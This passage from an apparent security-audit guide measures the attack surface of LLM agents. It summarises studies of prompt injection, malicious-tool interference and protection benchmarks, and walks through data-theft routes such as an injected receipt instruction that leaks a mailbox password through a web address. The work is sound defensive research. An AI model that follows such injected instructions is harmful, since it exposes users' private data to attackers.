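| Read-only tools | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Tools that change or send data | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Tools that run code | 0 | 1 | 0 |
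| Tools with excess permissions | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Installed packages | 80 | 210 | 60 |
| Packages that run code at installation | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Framework X is lower than framework Y on every count, so its weighted sum is lower for any positive weights. If *xᵢ* < *yᵢ* for every count *i*, then Σ *wᵢxᵢ* < Σ *wᵢyᵢ* for all *wᵢ* > 0. A single score would make this comparison seem more precise without adding information.

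X and Z are harder to compare because Z has more read-only tools (12 versus 6) but fewer tools that change or send data (1 versus 2) and fewer packages. If we count only tools, and give each read-only tool a weight of 1 and each tool that changes or sends data a weight of *c*, X scores 6 + 2*c* and Z scores 12 + *c*. Z has the lower score if *c* is more than 6. Someone worried mainly about damage or malicious packages would probably choose Z, but someone whose agent handles medical records might worry more about Z's 12 tools for reading data.

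The rule about being lower on every count works only if each count contains similar things. If the auditor had put all tools in one row, agent A from the earlier example would have looked safer with its six tools than agent B with its forty, so shells and other tools that run code need their own row.

Rescaling the counts doesn't solve the problem either. Packages often number in the hundreds, so in a plain sum they outweigh the tools, and it is tempting to divide each count by the largest value in the comparison. Suppose framework P has 20 tools and 100 packages, and framework Q has 10 tools and 180 packages. Their scores are:

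- P: 20/20 + 100/180 = 1.56
- Q: 10/20 + 180/180 = 1.50

Q comes out slightly lower. Now the auditor adds a third framework with 40 tools and 150 packages. The largest number of tools is now 40, so the scores become:

- P: 20/40 + 100/180 = 1.06
- Q: 10/40 + 180/180 = 1.25

Now P is lower, although neither P nor Q has changed.

### Combinations that a sum can't show

A weighted sum doesn't reflect what tools can do together, even when the weights are good. To steal data with a prompt injection, an attacker usually needs an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted text and has a way to send data out. An agent that lacks any one of these is much harder to use for theft. The sum adds points for each ability but doesn't show whether the agent has all three.

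The five tools that the expenses agent runs without approval, on arguments that outside text can influence, provide these abilities:

| Tool | Reads private data | Brings in outside text | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Yes | Yes, from receipts | No |
| Search the mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fetch a web page | No | Yes | Yes, in the address |
| Add a row to the spreadsheet | No | No | No |
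| Save a note to memory | No | No | No |

Two tools read private data, three bring in outside text and one sends data out. That makes 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 possible routes for theft. For instance, an instruction in a receipt could make the agent search the mailbox for a password and then request a web address that contains it.

If the owner removes the mailbox tool, the agent has four tools left, but 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 routes remain. If the owner instead limits the web tool to a few fixed addresses, nothing in the table can send data to an attacker, assuming that no outsider can see the spreadsheet. No routes then remain, even though the agent still has all five tools.

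A single tool can also supply all three abilities. A browser logged in to the user's email can read private messages, take in text from strangers and send data to any website. Marking the abilities tool by tool, as in the table, catches this case as well.

The formal model behind the metric can describe such combinations because it defines a potential attack as a sequence of actions, but the metric loses this information by adding up the items one at a time. In 2007, Manadhata and colleagues left for later work the question of when joining two systems is "safe", by which they mean that the combined measurement is no greater than the sum of the separate ones.

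### Rapid7's measurement of MCP servers

The security company Rapid7 looked at what real MCP servers offer. Its researcher found active code repositories that import the MCP development kit, discarded those that wouldn't run, and read the tool descriptions of the rest. The servers offered familiar abilities, such as reading and writing files, making web requests, querying databases, running local scripts and chaining tools together. Running arbitrary code was the least common ability, and most servers were low risk on their own.

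The post gives no counts or percentages, so it isn't clear how rare "least common" is, and other counts are a reason for caution. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 MCP services that anyone could reach over the internet on 28 April 2026. It classed 687 of them, about 5.5%, as "System Control" services, with functions such as running commands. That is a small share, but still a lot of such services to have on the open internet. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* found system operations in a much higher share of servers, 48%, but it looked at what a server's code does internally, not at what the server offers the model.

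Rapid7's main conclusion is that the risk comes from combining these abilities. It lists examples:

| Combination | What it could allow |
|---|---|
| Web requests and writing files | Planting content that stays on the machine |
| Database queries and tool chaining | Stealing data without being noticed |
| Writing files and planning | Corrupting results or changing settings |
| Web requests, planning and running code | Attacks in several stages |

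The list is useful for suggesting what an auditor should check, but it is too loose to use as a test. Agents plan and chain tools by definition, so any agent with a database tool matches the second row. Such an agent still needs a way to send the data out, which the row doesn't mention.

Combinations can also form across servers from different publishers. *MCP Poses Security Risks* summarizes a study in which 72% of the servers exposed at least one sensitive capability and 13% accepted input from unsafe sources. In some of the study's attacks on real setups, unsafe input from one server made another run commands automatically.

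Based on those percentages, if an owner picked *n* servers at random, the chance that at least one accepts unsafe input would be roughly 1 − 0.87ⁿ, or 50% for five servers and 75% for ten. Almost every set of five would also include a sensitive capability, because those are so common. Real owners don't choose servers at random, and having both unsafe input and a sensitive capability in one agent doesn't prove that an attack would work. But the estimate shows why auditing each server alone isn't enough.

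### Tools that interfere with other tools

A malicious tool can also exploit the legitimate tools around it. *Les Dissonances*, a study by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, tested this with tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex. It assumed that a developer had already installed one malicious tool alongside the others. An attacker can write that tool's description so that the model calls it just before or just after a legitimate one. The malicious tool may then be able to collect or change the data that passes between tools.

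The researchers built a program that creates a malicious tool for each target and tries the attack on a test agent. They confirmed the results by hand.

| | LangChain | LlamaIndex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools collected | 166 | 115 | 281 |
| Tools tested | 37 | 29 | 66 |
| The malicious tool got itself called | 27 | 23 | 50 (75%) |
| It also collected data | 27 | 21 | 48 (72%) |
| It also changed data | 22 | 23 | 45 (68%) |

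All the percentages are shares of the 66 tools tested. The paper's introduction can be read as saying that the 72% and 68% are shares of only the 50 tools in the row above them. The same counts would be 96% and 90% of those 50.

A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds, with the malicious tool placed either before or after it. This is a lenient criterion, and the program could revise an attack that failed too often. But most of the successful attacks worked repeatedly. The median success rate among the vulnerable tools was 100% for both frameworks when the malicious tool ran before its target, and 60% for LangChain and 80% for LlamaIndex when it ran after.

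The 75% applies only to the tools Li and colleagues tested from the two collections, which were fairly easy to set up and didn't need a paid account. They used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. The result also doesn't show how often developers install malicious tools.

These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the frameworks. Agents called the malicious tool with 73% of the LangChain tools and 79% of the LlamaIndex tools, but two more successes against LangChain would have almost closed the gap. The gap for changing data is wider, at 59% for LangChain and 79% for LlamaIndex, but the samples are small and weren't chosen to represent each framework.

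The 50 tools counted as "vulnerable" may contain no mistakes. The weakness appears only when the same model has access to both an honest tool and a malicious one, so an auditor who examined the honest tools one by one would miss it. LangChain's documentation makes such combinations more likely because it recommends importing whole sets of tools rather than single ones.

For a particular agent, the auditor can add two short lists to the table of counts. The first shows which tools read private data, bring in outside text or send data out, and how many routes for data theft they create. The second lists every publisher whose tools share a model with sensitive tools. If a publisher on the second list provides only a convenience, such as date formatting, the owner can remove its tool or move it to a separate agent that never receives private data.

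## Checking the counts against attacks and vulnerabilities

Removing a tool or tightening a permission lowers an agent's counts, but that doesn't prove attackers will do less harm. The most convincing evidence would come from following hundreds of agents for a year, recording what attackers did to each, and checking whether they did more harm to agents with higher counts. The comparison would have to account for differences in users and data, since an agent with ten tools at a bank will attract more attackers than one with thirty tools at a small hobby club.

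A controlled test is more practical. The auditor takes one agent, changes one thing the counts measure, such as its access to the network, and repeats the same attacks. If fewer attacks succeed, the count measures something those attacks depend on. The test can't show how often real attackers would try them. Vulnerability records and scanner findings are easier to collect, but they partly reflect where people have looked for flaws.

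### Switching protections on and off

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* reports controlled tests of this kind. The researchers identified ten security mechanisms in 40 coding harnesses and tested nine of them on six of the harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. They did not test the tenth, audit logging, because it records actions without preventing them.

The benchmark has 23 coding tasks. In each one, the user makes a legitimate request, but the researchers have planted malicious instructions in material the agent encounters, such as documentation or a tool's description. The agent can finish the work without following them. After each run, separate sets of automatic checks test whether the agent did the work and whether the attack had effects, such as a change to a protected file. The researchers planned 2,500 runs, ten for each combination of task, harness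 and setting, all with the model GLM-5.2.

In this table, "attack success" is the share of attack checks that found the effect, and "useful work" is the share of task checks the agent passed. "Off" and "on" refer to the mechanism.

| Mechanism | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Useful work, off | Useful work, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval of actions | 6 | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
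| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| List of allowed commands | 6 | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 4 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Permissions for MCP tools | 6 | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Filter for injected instructions | 1 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
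| Limits on untrusted projects | 5 | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% | 80.0% |

Automatic approval is the only mechanism here that removes a protection. When it was off, a second language model, not a person, reviewed the agent's requests. Attack success rose from 29.2% with this review to 95.6% with automatic approval, which is good evidence for keeping a separate count of tools that run without approval. But the value of review varied widely. With the reviewer in place, 81.7% of attack checks still succeeded in Codex CLI and none did in Qwen Code. A human reviewer might do better or worse than the model.

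The other eight mechanisms restrict what the agent can do or screen what it reads. Comparing each mechanism off and on, separately for each harness, gives 38 comparisons. With the mechanism on, attack success fell in 36 of them and stayed the same in two. That direction is what an auditor would expect from a smaller attack surface, but the size of the fall is much less predictable, ranging from 2.5 to 100 percentage points.

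Path restriction cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code and barely changed it in Qwen Code. The average of 46.9% is not close to the result for any of the four. An auditor who saw path restriction turned on in the settings would have counted a smaller permission for all four harnesses and been badly wrong about Claude Code and Qwen Code. The auditor therefore has to test a path rule before recording it as a limit.

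### What the protections cost

Protections can also stop agents from doing their job. With network isolation on, the agents passed 162 fewer task checks, and 161 of those involved network access that the task required. Read-only mode roughly halved the useful work, mostly because many tasks required the agents to change something.

Other restrictions interfered little with useful work. The list of forbidden commands even improved the results, partly because some successful attacks had spoiled the agent's report by copying a signing key into it. The limits on untrusted projects reduced useful work by a fifth, entirely because Gemini CLI refused to start. The other four harnesses still passed every task check, while attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

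Readers can't use the table to rank the mechanisms, because the researchers wrote different tasks for each one. Read-only mode, for example, had little to prevent, since only 10 of 120 attack checks succeeded without it. The samples are also smaller than the number of checks suggests. For automatic approval, each harness has 60 attack checks per setting, but they come from 20 runs, and one task supplies 50 of them. All the results depend on one model. The researchers chose harnesses that had nearly all ten mechanisms, so a typical harness may offer fewer protections.

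A harness may also have a protection that its users never turn on. Across the 40 harnesses, the researchers confirmed 205 implementations of the ten mechanisms. Excluding automatic approval, which is safer when off, 83 of the remaining 175 were off by default. In 69 of 130 cases for closed-source products, the raters couldn't determine whether a mechanism was present or what its default was.

### The same application in CrewAI and AutoGen

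Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested whether the choice of framework matters. It built the same investment assistant in CrewAI and in AutoGen, using the same instructions, models and tools. Each version has one agent that directs the work, one that gathers news and one that manages the user's shares.

The researchers ran nine attack scenarios on both versions. They concluded that most of the weaknesses were "largely framework-agnostic" and came from insecure design, poor configuration and unsafe tools. The outcomes below are grouped by what an auditor could have found in advance:

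| What the attacker obtained | Where an auditor could have seen the exposure |
|---|---|
| The list of agents, their instructions and their tool descriptions (three scenarios) | In none of the counts |
| Pages on the internal network | In the web reader's permissions |
| Private files and a cloud access token (two scenarios) | In the permissions of the tool that runs code |
| A database table and another user's data (two scenarios) | In a test or code review of the tools |
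| The user's conversation history, by way of a malicious web page | In the list of dangerous combinations |

By this grouping, the permission table and the list of combinations would have pointed to four of the nine scenarios. The two database scenarios depended on flaws in the tools, which the counts don't measure.

Unit 42's conclusion about frameworks is convincing for the case it tested, but the test made that result likely by giving both versions the same tools, which removed one of the main ways frameworks can differ. A developer who accepted each framework's defaults might get different tools, permissions and packages. The test therefore supports measuring the assembled agent and gives little reason to prefer either library.

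### Where reported flaws occur

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, collected 529 vulnerabilities reported since late 2022 in 77 open-source LLM projects. Most were not in agent frameworks:

| Type of project | Projects | Vulnerabilities | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications and front ends | 21 | 210 | 10.0 |
| Logging and operations | 11 | 124 | 11.3 |
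| Model training | 9 | 67 | 7.4 |
| Agent frameworks | 12 | 41 | 3.4 |
| Plugins and tool calling | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| All other types | 21 | 83 | 4.0 |

Agent frameworks account for about 8% of the total. An audit that covers only the framework can therefore miss the agent's web interface and the program that stores its logs, both of which often accept connections from other computers.

Wang and colleagues classed 431 of the 529 flaws (81.5%) as traditional, meaning they are familiar from other software, such as failing to check which user owns a file. Only 24 involved unsafe handling of the model's output, such as running code that an injected instruction had made the model write. An injection that misuses a permitted tool leaves no bug to report, so prompt injection could still be common despite this small count.

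The distribution also reflects where people looked. Of the 529 vulnerabilities, 348 (66%) came from huntr, a website that pays people to find flaws in AI software. Projects that attract paid bug hunters will have more reports. The researchers began with more than 560 repositories, so roughly 500 had no vulnerabilities in the final data, but that doesn't show they are safe.

### Advisory counts and researchers' attention

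PraisonAI, one of the harnesses in the OSCAR study, shows how much a review can change the numbers. Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* analyzed 1,352 advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities) for Python packages from January to June 2026. PraisonAI had 120 of them across three package names, more than any other project. LangChain and its related packages had six.

PraisonAI has 20 times as many advisories as LangChain, but a burst of research is a better explanation for much of the gap than a difference in danger. PraisonAI's advisories arrived in clusters, including 38 on 18 June, and several follow the same format, tracing bad input from one numbered line of code to another. Costa concludes that somebody audited the project systematically but can't tell whether they used AI.

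Of the 120 advisories, 83% had a severity of High or Critical. The flaws were presumably in the code before the audit, when PraisonAI's low count made the framework look safer than it was. All 120 advisories now list a fixed version, so a user who has updated may be safer than before despite the high total. To assess a particular agent, the auditor should count the flaws in the installed version, not the project's lifetime total.

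Costa wrote the analysis for Safety, a company that sells a vulnerability database. The figures come from its own export of the GitHub Advisory Database, and no single public page shows the daily count of 38. Readers can check it by searching the GitHub database by package name and publication date. Some advisories cover more than one of PraisonAI's packages, so adding the three package totals would count those more than once.

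Counts that rely on CVE numbers miss some advisories. In the same data, 69 of 347 advisories for AI software (20%) had no CVE, compared with 10% for other packages. Safety has a commercial reason to stress this gap. To include these advisories, the auditor should use a database that covers GitHub's advisories and match entries by both CVE and GitHub identifiers.

### 680 findings or 65

Scanner totals can change even more depending on how the results are sorted. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) scanned OpenClaw with Agent Audit, which produced 680 findings. An automated step then classed 615 (90.4%) as likely false positives, mostly because they concerned the broad privileges that OpenClaw intentionally gives its plugins. Of the remaining 65, the paper describes 31 as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review.

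A program did this sorting, and the paper describes no human check of the 615. If the program misjudged 5% of them, it missed about 31 real problems, as many as it confirmed. The three researchers who built Agent Audit also worked on the paper.

"False positive" also has a narrow meaning here. A plugin with broad privileges isn't a coding mistake if OpenClaw's developers intended it, but an attacker who controls the plugin still gets those privileges. The 615 findings may therefore belong in a count of permissions even if none is a flaw, just as a skill can be benign but highly exposed. Most of the remaining 65 concern credentials, including direct access to the macOS Keychain, where a Mac stores passwords. Some of that access is also intended, because OpenClaw is a personal assistant that uses the computer's stored credentials.

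OpenClaw's totals of 680 findings before sorting and 65 after can't be compared fairly with Agent Audit's earlier scan of six other agent projects, because the scans used different versions of the tool and the projects differ in size. The earlier scan reported 617 findings, an average of about 103 per project, so OpenClaw would look worse than all six combined if judged by its first total, but better than the average project if judged by its second. An auditor who publishes a scanner total should give the figures before and after sorting, the sorting rule and the number of findings that a person checked.

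### When a smaller surface is less safe

Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) point out in *A Survey on Security Metrics* that uninstalling a security program reduces the attack surface but doesn't necessarily make the computer safer. The program adds code, and it may run with high privileges and read files from untrusted sources, so installing it raises each count.

The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose the owner of the expenses agent adds a second model to review payments. The reviewer's packages raise the dependency count, and it reads text that an attacker may have written. Yet the tests of automatic approval suggest that a reviewer can stop many attacks. An auditor should list protective components separately, so that nobody removes one just to lower the total.

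Nayak, Marino and colleagues (2014), in *Some vulnerabilities are different than others*, argued that counts of flaws and attack surfaces give an incomplete picture of security. They proposed measuring the exercised attack surface, the part that attackers have actually targeted. For a computer *h* and a month *m*, it is

EAS(*h*, *m*) = the number of distinct vulnerabilities that attackers tried to exploit on *h* during *m*.

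The exercised surface is the number of distinct flaws in installed products that attackers try to exploit, whether or not they succeed. If attackers try one Windows flaw 40 times and one PDF reader flaw once, the exercised surface is 2.

Nayak and colleagues calculated it from nearly 300 million reports by Symantec security software on about 6.3 million computers. They also measured the exploitation ratio, which is the share of a product's known flaws that attackers have exploited. The ratio was 15% across Windows, Internet Explorer, Adobe Reader and Microsoft Office together, and below 35% for every product. The true ratios may be higher, because the researchers counted a flaw as exploited only if Symantec had a detection rule that named it.

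Attacks are also concentrated on a few vulnerabilities. Allodi's *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* studied 75.7 million attacks recorded from 2009 to 2012 and found that less than 10% of the exploited vulnerabilities accounted for more than 90% of the attacks. A count that weights every vulnerability equally does not show this concentration.

The field data offer some support for the objection about security programs. In *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces*, Dumitraș (2014) reports that the exploitation ratio fell noticeably after the release of Internet Explorer 7 and Adobe Reader 10. Both added a sandbox, which adds code but improves containment. However, Internet Explorer 7 also removed several old features to reduce its attack surface, so its improvement can't be credited to the sandbox alone.

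Pendleton and colleagues accept that the exercised surface is useful for studying past incidents but doubt that it predicts future ones, because attackers may attack parts they have so far ignored. This is a serious problem for a new agent, whose exercised surface starts at zero no matter how many tools it has.

Agents also lack a close equivalent of Symantec's detection rules, which recognize attempts on known flaws, because an attacker can reword an injected instruction endlessly. A workable substitute is to log suspected attacks and count the distinct pairs of channel and tool they involve. If the expenses agent's log for one month shows injected instructions in emails to pay a supplier and in a web page to search the mailbox, the count is two. This number can help the owner decide what to fix first, but it shouldn't replace the full list of routes.

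### Measurements to report beside the counts

The counts leave out several things that affect how much harm an attack does. An auditor can measure most of them directly. The results below for the expenses agent are invented.

| What the counts leave out | Measurement | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's resistance to injected text | Share of injection attempts that lead the model to call the attacker's chosen tool | 12 of 50 |
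| Isolation | Share of forbidden test operations that the protections block | 18 of 20 |
| Network exposure | Ports that another computer can reach, with and without a login | None |
| Value of the data | Most sensitive records within reach, and the largest possible payment | Bank details of 240 suppliers; €5,000 |
| Number of users | Installations of this version, and people who depend on each | 1 installation; 6 employees |

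A model that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If an attack fails in all of *n* independent runs, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 14% for 20 runs and about 3% for 100. An attacker who writes new instructions may also succeed where the auditor's fixed set failed.

To test isolation, the auditor can try harmless operations that the settings should forbid, such as creating an empty file outside the permitted folder or contacting a test server. The auditor should also run a set of normal tasks with the same settings and report how many the agent completes.

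Measuring network exposure requires a scan from another computer, because a program that accepts outside connections can look the same as one that doesn't when checked from its own machine. Wang and colleagues found 63,243 LLM services that answered over the public internet. They linked 45.6% of these services to at least one remotely exploitable flaw by matching version numbers. They didn't confirm the flaws by breaking in, and a version match can be wrong.

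The value of the data is hard to put into one number, so it is better to name the worst thing an attacker could reach. The number of users matters most for a framework or product, since one flaw can affect every installation. In the same study, three projects (Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify) accounted for 91.6% of the vulnerable services. GitHub stars and downloads only roughly indicate the number of installations, because one person can download a package many times and never run it.

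### Measurements from traces

A trace of each attack can show which part of the agent stopped it. Suppose the auditor plants 50 instructions in test receipts and the traces show the following:

| Stage | Attempts that got this far |
|---|---|
| The instruction reached the model | 50 |
| The model called the tool | 12 |
| The harness ran the call | 3 |
| The intended harm occurred | 3 |

The overall success rate is 3/50, or 6%, which is the model's failure rate (12/50) multiplied by the harness's failure rate once the model had made the call (3/12). If a new model follows half of the instructions and the harness still lets a quarter of the calls through, the success rate will rise to about 12.5%. An auditor who recorded only the 6% couldn't make this estimate.

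These figures depend on the quality of the log. Nian and colleagues propose two measures of it:

- Action coverage rate: the share of relevant actions that appear in the log.
- Record fidelity: for the actions in the log, the average share of the necessary details that it preserves.

Suppose the agent takes 10 relevant actions in a test and the log contains 8 of them. Each entry should include the tool, its arguments, its result, the time and any approval. Six entries have all five details, and two have only the tool and the time. Coverage is 8/10 = 0.8, and fidelity is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.4)/8 = 0.85. The auditor can know the true number of actions by replacing the model with a script that makes a fixed set of calls.

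The auditor can also report the share of the owner's rules that can be checked from the log. If a rule requires approval for every payment but the log omits approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, even if every payment is recorded. Retries also matter, because an auditor will see an employee-approved email differently if the log shows that the harness had blocked an earlier version.
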